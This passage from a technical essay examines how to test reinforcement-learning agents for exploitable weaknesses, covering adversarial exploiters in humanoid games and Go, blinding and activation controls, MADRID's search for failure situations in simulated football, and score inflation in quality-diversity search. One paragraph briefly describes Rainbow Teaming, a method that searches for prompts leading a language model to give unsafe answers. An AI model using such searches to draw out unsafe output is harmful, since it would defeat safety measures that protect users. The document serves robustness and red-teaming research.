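To measure robustness, they froze one strategy and had a language model write a counter-strategy. After every four matches, the model read what had happened and revised the text of its counter-strategy. This continued for ten rounds, and the frozen strategy's score was its lowest average payoff in any round. The table compares this score with the average payoff in a tournament among all nine methods in the study. Higher is better in both columns.

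| How the model wrote the strategy | Tournament | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.533 | 0.421 |
| Reasoning about the other players | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Single attempt | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Debate | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Answering only the latest strategy | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Self-reflection | 0.477 | 0.348 |

Fictitious play here means that the model repeatedly wrote a best response to a summary of the other players' past strategies. In the tournament, it performed almost the same as the method that asks the model to reason about the other players, but it did clearly better under attack.

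The repeated prisoner's dilemma is an extreme example. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. The strategies written by reasoning about the other players averaged 0.385 in the tournament and zero under attack. Answering only the latest strategy soon led to constant defection, which no attacker can exploit. This scored 0.899 in the tournament and 0.469 under attack.

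For most methods, the lowest payoff came in rounds two to four, and later attackers often did worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that ten rounds are enough to estimate exploitability in most cases. But an attacker that has stopped improving may be stuck, and a better writer or a different first draft might have produced a stronger one.

Taking the lowest of ten rounds also makes a strategy look weaker than it is. If each round's score came from 32 matches (four in each of the experiment's eight repetitions), a strategy with a true win rate of 50 percent in every round would score about 36 percent in its lowest one. This affects all the methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores. Replaying the best counter-strategy in new matches would remove the problem.

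### Is the test fair?

One objection is that the exploiter practices for millions of steps against a frozen agent, one that can't learn in return. A human striker who lost one penalty to a goalkeeper lying on the ground would probably just shoot the next time, but the frozen striker makes the same mistake in every game. On this view, the agent loses because it is frozen, and the test reveals little about how well it plays.

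Gleave and colleagues reply that deployed policies are often frozen too. In safety-critical systems, developers usually validate a policy and then stop changing it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. Anyone who can play such a system repeatedly has the same advantage as the exploiter. Continued learning may not remove this advantage, because an attacker could train against an imitation of the agent, or buy a copy of the product and reset it to its factory state whenever it adapts.

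Practice alone also can't explain the results. The ordinary blocker had trained against versions of the runner for hundreds of millions of steps, far longer than the exploiter, and it won only 47 percent of games. Some agents could pass the test however long the exploiter practiced. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) points out that nobody could exploit a policy that played a Nash equilibrium. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses each move with probability one third, an opponent gains no advantage from practicing against it, even for a million rounds.

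A frozen policy with a memory can even adapt within a match, because its fixed rule for choosing actions may be to change tactics after being fooled once. The striker in the shootout has a memory and still fails, though it has only one shot in the game to learn from.

The objection is right that the exploiter's 86 percent does not predict how often the runner would lose to people who had never played against it. If the agent keeps learning, the exploiter's advantage may also disappear quickly. Bui and colleagues give the example of an exploiter that trains against a player who always chooses rock. It learns to play paper and wins every round until the other player switches to scissors, after which it loses every round.

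Bui and colleagues also prove a bound for an agent that changes only slightly. If the agent's action probabilities stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original ones in every state (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the result an exploiter can reach by training changes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $D$ is the largest possible difference between the two players' rewards in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about $11{,}700\, D\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. No two results can differ by more than $200\,D$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003. For an agent that learns at a normal pace, it guarantees nothing.

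An evaluator can measure the effect directly by letting the agent learn during the evaluation games and counting how many it loses before it recovers. If the developers plan to keep training the agent after release, the evaluation should report both this number and the frozen agent's result.

### Choices that change the verdict

The 20 million steps of the original experiment don't include the search for good training settings. Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations on two of the games, in addition to manual tuning. If each trial had run to full length, a single game's trials would have used two billion steps, more than any of the agents' own training. An evaluator who copies the settings can skip this search, but one who attacks a new kind of agent may have to do a similar one. The computation needed also varies by game. Training Wang and colleagues' Go exploiter took up to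 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

Plotting the exploiter's win rate during training helps show whether it trained for long enough. If the win rate is still rising at the end, the run was too short. A flat curve could mean that the exploiter found the best response or that it got stuck. The evaluator can learn more by running the same search against an agent with a known weakness, such as the runner in humanoid games. If the search can't find an opponent that beats the runner by a wide margin, its failure against another agent is little evidence that the other agent is robust.

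The exploiter's starting point affects which weaknesses it finds, so it makes sense to try more than one. Gleave and colleagues started from random networks. They expected this to work even when an agent and its training partner had settled into a standoff that no small change would break, because a random start is probably far from the partner's style. Starting from a copy of an ordinary opponent lets the exploiter begin at that opponent's level. In Sumo Ants, this alone would have done better than every exploiter trained from scratch, provided the evaluator kept the best checkpoint. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a third option for Go, starting from an early checkpoint of a previous exploiter.

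More access to the agent usually allows a stronger search for weaknesses. The methods that need the least access only play games against the agent, while tree search also needs its replies in positions the exploiter chooses. An exploiter could in principle also use the network's weights, which Gleave and colleagues list as future work. A developer testing its own agent has all of this access, so it has little reason to test with less than an outsider could get.

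The number of seeds matters most when no run finds a weakness. If each training run has a one in five chance of finding one, five runs will all miss it about a third of the time. The evaluator should publish the result of every run, not just the best. If all five runs win 80 percent of their games, the weakness is probably easy to find. If one wins 80 percent and the other four win 10 percent, there may be other weaknesses that no run has found.

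## Finding out why the agent lost

An agent might lose to an exploiter because the exploiter is better at the game, or because the exploiter is unfamiliar, in which case many other strange opponents should beat the agent too. Or the exploiter's particular behavior might steer the agent into bad actions. An evaluator needs to know which explanation is right, because an agent that loses to a better player isn't necessarily brittle.

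Two control experiments that Gleave and colleagues ran on the humanoid games help separate these explanations. The first replaced the exploiter with random and motionless opponents. The second kept the exploiter but prevented the agent from seeing it.

| Explanation | Random and motionless opponents | The agent, when it can't see the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| The exploiter is better at the game | Lose | Still loses |
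| The exploiter is merely unfamiliar | Win often | Recovers |
| The exploiter steers the agent | Lose | Recovers |

### Random and motionless opponents

Random and motionless opponents won less than 1 percent of games against the wrestlers and the runner, but they won much more often in the penalty shootout.

The runner's result is the most informative. The motionless blocker applies no force at any joint, so it presumably collapses, yet the runner gets past it. A body on the ground is therefore not enough to stop the runner, and something more specific about the exploiter's posture or movements must matter.

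The wrestling result is weaker evidence about unfamiliarity because a limp or flailing humanoid falls over and loses however badly the agent plays. A better control would be an opponent with its joints locked in the exploiter's kneeling position.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the agents are robust to unfamiliar observations that nobody has optimized against them. But they tested only two kinds of strange opponent, and other kinds might do better against the agents.

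In other games, an agent can lose just because its opponent's play is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues found that an older KataGo network, choosing its moves without looking ahead, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. Looking ahead a little made the network much harder to beat.

*IB-RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in dialogue agents that train against one frozen counterpart and then do much worse with others. It measures the drop as the average reward with the training counterpart minus the average reward with held-out ones. If $R$ is the reward from a conversation and $w$ is how many times more likely that conversation is with the new counterparts than with the old one, the drop equals

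$$-\text{Cov}(R, w),$$

with the covariance taken over conversations with the training counterpart. The drop is positive when the agent earns its highest rewards in conversations that the new counterparts make rarer. But a tougher negotiator would also make those conversations rarer, so the drop alone can't distinguish an unfamiliar counterpart from a better one.

### Missed shots in the shootout

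In the shootout, random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30 to 50 percent of games, but they get credit for every shot the striker misses. Their win rate mostly measures how often the striker fails without real opposition, although a strange-looking goalkeeper may cause some of those failures.

We can use it to correct the other results. Let $m$ be the share of games a passive goalkeeper wins and $W$ the share another goalkeeper wins. If the striker would have missed the same shots anyway, the other goalkeeper prevents this share of the remaining goals:

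$$\frac{W - m}{1 - m}.$$

For $m$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the ordinary goalkeeper that won 80 percent of games prevented 60 to 71 percent of the remaining goals. The exploiter, which won 93 percent, prevented 86 to 90 percent. These figures are rough because the range for $m$ covers several strikers.

The rerun in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* also tested random and motionless goalkeepers against each striker. The table shows the percentage of games the goalkeeper won, again assuming it won whenever the striker didn't. The last column gives the range across three exploiters, each trained against a different striker.

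| Striker | Random | Motionless | Best ordinary goalkeeper | Exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 62–64 |
| 2 | 55 | 59 | 67 | 67–68 |
| 3 | 32 | 39 | 62 | 82–83 |

Against striker 1, the best ordinary goalkeeper won 42 percent of games, barely more than a limp body did. An evaluator who saw only that win rate might think the goalkeeper was making saves, but a limp body would probably have won most of those games too.

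The exploiters also did about as well against unfamiliar strikers as against the one they trained on. If each had learned the quirks of one striker, it should have done worse against the others. Either the three strikers share a weakness, or lying on the ground is a reasonably good way to defend against this kind of striker. Hiding the goalkeeper from the striker could help decide between these explanations.

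### Hiding the exploiter from the agent

Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by fixing the blocker's position in the runner's observations at a value from a typical starting position. The runner's policy and the physics stayed the same. If the exploiter won by getting in the way, the blinded runner should still run into it. The table shows the percentage of games the runner won.

| Runner | Against the ordinary blocker | Against the exploiter |
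|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 53 | 14 |
| Blinded | 22 | 99 |

The blinded runner almost always beat the exploiter, so the exploiter was not physically stopping it. Random and motionless blockers had also failed to stop the runner, so unfamiliarity alone is an unlikely explanation. The best remaining explanation is that seeing the exploiter leads the runner to take bad actions.

In Bui and colleagues' tests, the exploiter won nearly as often when it couldn't see the runner, so "steering" doesn't have to involve reacting to what the runner does.

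Gleave and colleagues show in their slides that the four results form a cycle. The exploiter beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the exploiter. Neither runner is better against both blockers. A runner that was blinded in a random third of its games would win about 42 or 43 percent against either blocker, compared with the sighted runner's 14 percent against the exploiter. Someone could still train a new exploiter against that mixture.

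Blinding can also damage the agent so badly that we learn nothing from the test. In the rerun, blinding worked for the runner, which won more than 99 percent of games against the exploiter. But the blinded strikers scored in at most 1 percent of games against a motionless goalkeeper, compared with 41 to 61 percent when they were not blinded.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* attributes the result to the way the test fixed the goalkeeper's position. The striker observes the goalkeeper's position relative to its own, so if that value stays constant while the striker moves, the goalkeeper seems to move with it. The paper suggests that Gleave and colleagues, who report a similar trend in their other games, avoided this by updating the relative position. An evaluator should first check that the blinded agent can beat a motionless opponent.

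### Why seeing more can hurt

An ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by getting free information. Let $U(a)$ be the result of taking action $a$, and let $x$ be the opponent's position. Then

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid x]\right].$$

The left side is the best expected result without looking at the opponent. The right side is the expected result of looking first and then choosing the best action given what one sees. The right side can't be lower, because any action available without looking is still available afterward.

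The same reasoning applies to the runner, since the exploiter's policy is fixed. A runner that sees the exploiter could ignore it and do what the blinded runner does, so the best sighted policy must win at least 99 percent of games against the exploiter. The actual runner's network applies a rule it learned from the blockers it met in training, rather than working out the best action each time. This rule gives bad actions when the exploiter is in view.

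An ideal Bayesian agent that updates its beliefs correctly on everything it sees could still lose more after looking at its opponent if its starting beliefs were wrong. The guarantee that looking won't hurt applies to the results the agent expects under those beliefs. For example, an agent certain that every blocker stands up might misread one that lies down.

Information about an opponent can also help when that opponent is unfamiliar. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) tested agents in a game where fog limits what they see. Some agents had a heatmap of where the opponent might be. In thick fog, they scored 0.64 more goals than ordinary agents against the training opponent and 0.31 more against an opponent they had never met. When the researchers blocked the heatmap, the same agents scored 0.47 and 0.37 fewer goals than ordinary agents, respectively.

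The blinded agents did worse than agents that had never had a heatmap, probably because the blinded agents had learned to depend on it. The blinded runner may have the same problem, so we can't use its 22 percent against the ordinary blocker to estimate how well a runner could do if it trained without seeing its opponent.

### Comparing activations across opponents

Gleave and colleagues also looked for signs of the exploiter's effect inside the agent's network. They recorded the activations, or outputs, of two layers of 64 units each, which gave 128 numbers per time step.

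They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent. This model describes the usual activations as a set of overlapping clouds. It gives an activation vector $h$ the probability density

$$q(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, N(h; \mu_k, C_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ its center and $C_k$ its shape. A low density means that the network is in a state that would be unusual against the ordinary opponent. The researchers collected 20,000 time steps against each opponent and kept some of the ordinary games aside to check the fit.

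The exploiter produced the least likely activations, but the random opponent's were only slightly more likely, and the random opponent hardly ever beat the runner. Unusual activations alone therefore can't be enough to make the agent lose. In the humanoid wrestling game, even ordinary opponents from other training runs produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's, so an evaluator who treated every unlikely activation as a sign of an attack would have flagged normal wrestlers.

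The researchers also used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar points close together. One striker's activations against the exploiter formed a separate region from its activations against the ordinary goalkeeper, and were more spread out than those against the random goalkeeper. The plot depends partly on a setting called perplexity, which the researchers chose for the clearest display. t-SNE is useful for spotting differences, but it doesn't measure how much they matter.

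The activations are evidence that the exploiter puts the network in an unusual state. To show that this state causes the loss, someone would have to change the activations and see whether the agent recovers. Blinding makes a similar change to the network's input, so it is stronger evidence about the cause than the activations are.

### Does a larger body make the attack easier?

The exploiters' failure against ants fits the idea that an attack works better when more of the numbers the agent observes come from the opponent's body (24 for a humanoid, 15 for an ant). But ants are also more stable, which could help explain the failure. Results from the humanoid games suggest that the count of observed numbers isn't the only factor. The exploiter controlled a humanoid in both blocking and wrestling, yet it won 86 percent of games against the runner and 62 percent against the middle wrestler. In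 wrestling, it had to stay upright, so it couldn't use many of the postures available to the blocker.

The attacks on ants may also have failed because the search for exploiters was poor. In the rerun, the exploiters were hardly more dangerous than a motionless ant. The ants won 60 to 69 percent of games against the exploiters trained to beat them and 60 to 71 percent against a motionless ant, but only 34 to 44 percent against ordinary ants.

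A cleaner experiment would keep the humanoid body and train several runners that each see a different number of the blocker's joints. Researchers could then train exploiters against each runner and compare the results.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) gets closer to this by comparing versions of Leduc poker that differ mainly in size. Its adversary harms the agent by removing some of its available actions, while a control removes actions at random. The targeted removals did 2.2 times as much damage as the random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. This supports the idea that larger games give an attacker more opportunities to do damage. But the number of states in a poker game is a different measure of size from the number of joints a runner observes, and an ordinary opponent can't remove the agent's actions.

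### Tracing the mistake in Go

In Go, Wang and colleagues could identify a single bad action and test whether it caused the loss. They trained one exploiter against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead. KataGo lost 247 of 250 games by passing too early, which let the exploiter end the game while the exploiter was ahead. After its last move in each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent.

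The exploiter's network predicted the scores accurately, so a neural network could judge these positions. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a handwritten rule that stopped it from passing early. The exploiter lost all 1,600 games against this version, which confirms that it had been winning through the passes.

A different exploiter beat KataGo even with this rule, by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. A group of stones stays on the board while it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to the group. KataGo often evaluates a ring as safe when the ring is about to lose its last liberties.

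To test whether the ring itself caused the losses, the researchers made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is a better test than comparing an exploiter with an ordinary opponent, because little besides the ring changes.

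The researchers then compared the network's activations on the paired positions. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations covering the board. In layer 26, two channels changed across the entire board. The same two channels differed between this network and a later version that had trained on ring positions. When the ring was already broken and they moved an unrelated stone, the two channels showed no unusual change.

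The mistake may still start elsewhere, since the two versions of the network began to differ substantially around layer 21. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to the same place. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as safe. To test whether the two channels matter, one could replace their values with those from the broken ring and see whether KataGo's evaluation improves.

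*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board step by step. The researchers trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program also lost to ring attacks, so the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but this result doesn't establish that.

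A readable signal inside a network may also have little to do with the network's mistakes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studied models that predict moves in a board game. The researchers used a probe, a small additional network that reads the board position from the model's activations, and searched for move sequences that made the model predict an illegal move. For models trained on one of the larger datasets, only 11 to 33 percent of these illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. A mistaken reading of the board therefore did not explain most of the illegal moves.

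In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to an agent's actions, record how the total reward changes, and fit a simpler causal model to the results. They used this method to find biases and failures in policies for a pendulum and for robot table tennis. It could also help identify which movements make the runner fall when the exploiter is in view.

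## Searching for match situations in which the agent errs

An evaluator can test the agent against existing opponents by changing where the match starts, instead of training an exploiter to play in a new way from the usual start. For example, if a match starts with half the defenders upfield and the ball in front of their goal, the agent may face decisions it rarely met in training. This test needs a simulator that can place the players anywhere.

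Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* and tested it on one of the strongest agents in simulated soccer. MADRID varies the starting position and the opponent together, because a position that is harmless against one opponent may be a problem against another.

### TiZero's record

The agent, TiZero, plays Google Research Football, a simulation of full soccer matches between teams of 11. At each step, a player chooses one of 19 actions, such as passing, shooting or sprinting in some direction, rather than controlling individual joints as the humanoids do. A match lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes, under the usual rules, including offside. The game involves chance, so the same shot from the same place may score one time and miss the next.

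Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained *TiZero* from scratch for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two graphics processors. One network controls all ten outfield players, and a simple script controls the goalkeeper. In the first stage, the players started close to the opponent's goal, then farther away as they improved. In the second stage, TiZero played against its own saved versions. Part of the time, it met each version with a probability proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ was its chance of beating that version. Under this rule, a version it beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one it beat 90 percent of the time.

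In a comparison of seven systems, TiZero won 85.0 percent of its matches and lost 6.5 percent. The next best system, TiKick, won 54.3 percent. TiZero also ranked first on JiDi, a public leaderboard, in October 2022, with a win rate of 95.8 percent. Lin and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Mastering Multi-Agent Football", show TiZero's defenders setting an offside trap and a forward timing a run to stay onside.

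This is better evidence than a self-play win rate, because several of the opponents came from other developers. But an average over full matches is of little use for judging how the agent plays in positions that seldom occur.

### How the search works

MADRID treats a starting situation as a list of 42 numbers, the two coordinates of each of the 20 outfield players and the ball. It divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. It also uses 51 reference policies, which are other players to compare with TiZero: 48 checkpoints from TiZero's own training and the game's easy, medium and hard scripted bots. With one grid for each reference policy, there are 160 × 51 = 8,160 places to store a situation. The search then works as follows:

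1. Fill some of the cells with random situations.
2. Pick a saved situation, along with its reference policy.
3. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
4. Play the new situation four times and estimate how much better the reference policy does than TiZero.
5. Find the cell for the ball's new position. Save the situation there if the cell is empty or if the new estimate is higher than the one already saved.

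Each game ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match.

MADRID uses a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Its algorithm is a variant of MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found in each cell of a grid. In each cell, MADRID keeps the situation that looks worst for TiZero. A search for the single worst situation might return many versions of the same goalmouth scramble, while the grid makes MADRID search for errors across the whole field.

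The search requires only observations of TiZero's play, not access to the network's weights, but it takes a lot of computation. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor and ten CPUs. Samvelyan and colleagues describe three runs for each reference policy, which would come to about 1,300 days of graphics-processor time. Training TiZero took 90 days of graphics-processor time, although it relied more heavily on CPUs.

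### Estimating regret

Like MAESTRO, MADRID has to estimate regret because nobody knows the best policy. It uses a reference policy in its place. Let $u_\theta(p, p')$ be the expected result for policy $p$ against policy $p'$ from starting situation $\theta$. If $r$ is the reference policy and $t$ is TiZero, the estimated regret is

$$u_\theta(r, t) - u_\theta(t, t).$$

The result is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if nobody scores. Both terms have TiZero as the second team, so the difference is how much the first team would gain by replacing TiZero with the reference policy. The best policy would do at least as well as the reference policy, so with exact expected results this difference can't exceed the true regret. The reference policy can therefore be weak overall, as long as it does better than TiZero in some situations.

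Suppose the four repetitions of one situation go like this:

| Repetition | Reference policy against TiZero | TiZero against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. The maximum is 2, reached when the reference policy scores every time and TiZero concedes every time from the same starting positions. In one grid, Samvelyan and colleagues found a situation with an estimate of 1.75. With four repetitions, seven of the eight games must have had the result that maximizes regret, and the eighth must have ended without a goal.

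The estimated regret can also be 1 when the reference policy doesn't score, if it avoids conceding in a position where TiZero concedes. MADRID finds a weakness in TiZero's defense only if the reference policy exploits it more often than TiZero does. If TiZero defends a corner of the field so badly that any team would score from there, including TiZero itself, both terms are 1 and the estimated regret is 0.

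### What the search found

When players started in random positions on the field, TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies, with an average estimated regret just below zero. An evaluator who looked only at this average would have concluded that TiZero copes well with unfamiliar positions.

In about 90 percent of the situations the search saved, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70 percent of games, and most of the other games ended without a goal. For comparison, TiZero conceded about 1.15 goals per full match in the tests by Lin and colleagues, or roughly 0.05 per 128 steps. Part of this difference arises because many of the saved situations start with the ball much closer to a goal than usual.

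MADRID found high estimates in every part of the field, but they tended to be higher when the reference policy started near the goal it was attacking. Stronger reference policies also produced higher estimates. The latest checkpoints produced the highest, and the scripted bots produced about the same as checkpoints from the middle of training.

TiZero may have trained against some of these checkpoints, so they don't count as held-out opponents. The starting position may matter more than the opponent. An evaluator could check this by replaying a situation found with one reference policy using the other 50. If most of them do better than TiZero, TiZero probably handles the position badly. If only one does, that policy may have a trick that works against TiZero.

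### Own goals, offside passes and slow runners

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the situations with the highest estimates and described 11 kinds of mistake. The most obvious is the own goal. From some positions, TiZero's players turn and shoot into their own net, even though no opponent forces them to. From the same positions, the reference policies counterattack and often score.

TiZero also often passes to teammates who are clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. The reference policies run toward the goal instead. Missing information is unlikely to explain the mistake, because TiZero's observations mark teammates who may be offside. The finding is consistent with Lin and colleagues' examples in which TiZero seems to understand offside, because a policy can learn to time its runs in familiar attacks without learning a rule that holds wherever the players stand.

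The third mistake is failing to stop an opponent who runs slowly with the ball. TiZero's players sprint all the time, and its defenders mostly try to block an attacker's path instead of tackling. In one example, a slow attacker goes past three of them and scores. This may be because TiZero trained against earlier versions of itself. If those versions also sprinted all the time, its defenders would have had little practice against slower players.

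TiZero also makes several mistakes in front of the opponent's goal. It shoots from narrow angles or while sprinting, or doesn't pass to a teammate in a better position. Against the scripted bots, its most common mistake was hesitating before shooting and losing the ball, whereas the bots shot immediately. Samvelyan and colleagues also saw a player run back and forth aimlessly, and a whole team retreat while its only attacker had the ball near the opponent's goal.

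### Would these situations come up in a real match?

MADRID can put any outfield player almost anywhere, including in arrangements that two competent teams would never reach. TiZero also has a memory of earlier moments in the match, which presumably starts empty in these tests, even when the ball is already in front of the goal. In a real match, many steps of play would normally come before such an attack, so the missing memory could cause some of the mistakes.

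The findings are compatible with TiZero's strong record. If a situation has a regret of 1 but comes up only once in 1,000 matches, playing it perfectly would improve TiZero's average result by only about a thousandth of a goal per match. The situation would matter much more if an opponent could bring it about on purpose, as an exploiter might learn to do.

An evaluator could make the test more realistic by starting the search from positions in recorded matches and limiting how far it can move the players. The evaluator could also let the match run for a while before the test begins, so that the agent's memory fills up. Some mistakes are easy to look for in ordinary matches. For example, an evaluator could count how often TiZero passes to an offside teammate. If it does so regularly, the search has found a common fault, but if it almost never does, the fault probably depends on the unusual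 starting positions.

### Why the estimates are too high

Even if the situations were realistic, the estimates would probably exaggerate TiZero's mistakes. Suppose that from a certain position, TiZero and the reference policy each score against TiZero half the time, and otherwise nobody scores. The true difference between them is zero, but with four games for each policy, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.35 and will be 0.5 or higher about 14 percent of the time.

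MADRID then keeps the highest estimate in each cell. If $r_i$ is the true difference for situation $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is an unbiased estimate of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat r_i\right] \ge \max_i r_i.$$

If the search tries one candidate per iteration, 5,000 iterations over 160 cells give each cell about 30 candidates. If all 30 were like the example above, the highest estimate would average about 0.69, even though TiZero did as well as the reference policy in all of them. Almost every cell would then seem to show a weaker policy beating TiZero. So the 90 percent figure alone isn't enough to show that TiZero errs in 90 percent of the saved situations.

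Lucky estimates can also keep the search from saving real weaknesses. If a situation with a true difference of 0 gets a lucky estimate of 0.75, a later situation with a true difference of 0.6 and an accurate estimate can't replace it. The search never rechecks the saved estimate.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured this problem in four simulated tasks with random noise, three of them involving walking robots. Of the methods they compared, standard MAP-Elites overestimated its saved solutions the most. In three of the tasks, it overestimated them more than a version that tried a new random solution each time. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps making small changes to solutions that scored well, so it tests many similar solutions until one scores well by chance.

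Luck may also affect one of MADRID's own comparisons. Samvelyan and colleagues ran another search that kept the highest estimate in each cell but always tried new random situations instead of changing saved ones. MADRID ended with higher estimates. Both searches keep lucky results, but MADRID may keep more of them because it spends more time on situations similar to its earlier successes, where goals are probably common and results vary more. In one of Flageat and Cully's tasks, the random version had the better collection after they retested the saved solutions.

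The videos are still good evidence that some of the weaknesses are real. They show a player turning around and shooting at its own goal, which luck doesn't explain, even though it can explain why a shot went in. This makes the recorded behavior more convincing than the estimates. However, the videos come from the highest-ranked situations, so we can't use them to judge how common the mistakes are.

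### Replaying the saved situations

The remedy is to freeze the collection when the search ends and replay every saved situation with new random seeds. The new games did not influence which situations the search kept, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the true difference. In the example above, the estimate would fall from about 0.69 to around zero.

Researchers who use quality-diversity search in noisy tasks already replay solutions to correct their archives. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the original collections "illusory archives" and reports results only from corrected ones. Flageat and Cully say that earlier studies replayed each solution 50 times; they themselves used 512 replays and took the median. For MADRID, the mean would be better than the median, because regret is a difference between expected results. For example, if a reference policy scored in 40 percent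 of games and nobody scored in the rest, its median result would be 0.

*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) gives a simple measure of the inflation:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after replay}}{\text{original score}}.$$

If the average estimated regret fell from 0.8 to 0.5 on replay, the loss would be 37.5 percent.

One new game per policy in each of the 8,160 saved situations would be enough to estimate the average regret quite precisely, but judging a particular situation takes many more replays of it. In the example where each policy scores half the time, 100 games per policy would reduce the standard error from 0.35 to 0.07. If the evaluator then picks the ten worst situations to publish, their figures should come from another set of games to avoid reintroducing the same bias.

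Samvelyan and colleagues don't report replaying the saved situations, and neither does Samvelyan's thesis, which covers the same experiment. They averaged four repetitions during the search and ran the search with three random seeds. The three runs show how much the results vary between searches, but they don't remove the bias, because each run keeps its own luckiest estimates. The true share of situations in which a weaker policy does better than TiZero is therefore unknown and may be well below 90 percent.

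A simple control would be to run the search with TiZero itself as the reference policy. TiZero's true regret relative to itself is zero in every situation, so any positive average in the grid would come from luck. This control would also help explain why the latest checkpoints produced the highest estimates. They may be better at exploiting TiZero's mistakes, but they probably also play more like TiZero, and when two policies are about equally good, luck alone is often enough to put the reference policy ahead.

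### Later methods

Newer search methods account for lucky results while they run. Flageat and Cully found that testing every candidate more times could make the search explore less and miss good solutions. They proposed two methods that instead retest the saved solutions in every round and drop those that no longer perform well. On their hardest task, controlling a simulated ant, these methods did better than all the others. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) combine many such methods in one modular system and recommend a new one, Extract-ME, as a first choice for noisy tasks. An evaluator who repeats the TiZero test could use one of these methods, but should still replay the final collection.

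Samvelyan's thesis applies the same idea to language models with Rainbow Teaming, a method that searches for prompts that lead a model to give unsafe answers. The grid has categories of risk and styles of attack instead of ball positions, and a language model rewrites the saved prompts instead of moving players. The thesis reports that developers used the method to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

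MADRID searches only for starting situations, and its reference policies stay fixed. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) instead search for new strategies on both sides of a contest. Their method, GAME, first looks for many different ways to beat a fixed set of opponents, then selects some of the strategies it found and searches for ways to beat those, and so on. They tested it on Pong, a cat-and-mouse game, and a game of pursuers and evaders.

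GAME must select which strategies to keep as the next opponents. The original version chose strategies that behaved differently from one another, but Anne and colleagues got better and more varied results by running a tournament before choosing. One of their rules groups strategies by how they rank their opponents. If two cats both catch mouse A most easily, then B, then C, they pose much the same challenge, even if they move differently.

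An evaluator could use a similar rule to choose reference policies for a search like MADRID. Many of TiZero's 48 checkpoints may succeed and fail in the same situations, so a few might be enough. The evaluator could use the time saved to search with other developers' policies, which may expose mistakes that TiZero's own checkpoints share.

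## Repairing the agent and testing it again

Once an evaluator has found an opponent that beats the agent, the obvious repair is to train the agent against that opponent. The repaired agent will usually win the rematch, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it trained against that opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock and an exploiter learns to choose paper. The player then trains against the exploiter until it always chooses scissors. It now beats this exploiter every round, but its exploitability is still 1, because a new exploiter only has to learn to choose rock.

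A repair should therefore count as successful only if a newly trained exploiter fails against the repaired agent. The standard for failure depends on the game. In the humanoid running game, ordinary blockers win about half the time, so a new exploiter fails if it does no better than they do. In Go, a top program should practically never lose to a player whom amateurs can beat, so if such an exploiter wins even 5 percent of its games, the program still has a weakness. The evaluator should also test the repaired agent against the old exploiter and ordinary opponents again, since a repair can damage skills the agent already had.

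### Repairing the humanoid runner

Gleave and colleagues ran all of these checks on the runner that lost to a blocker lying on the ground. They repaired it by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new data. One version of the runner trained only against the exploiter. The other trained against either the exploiter or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each game.

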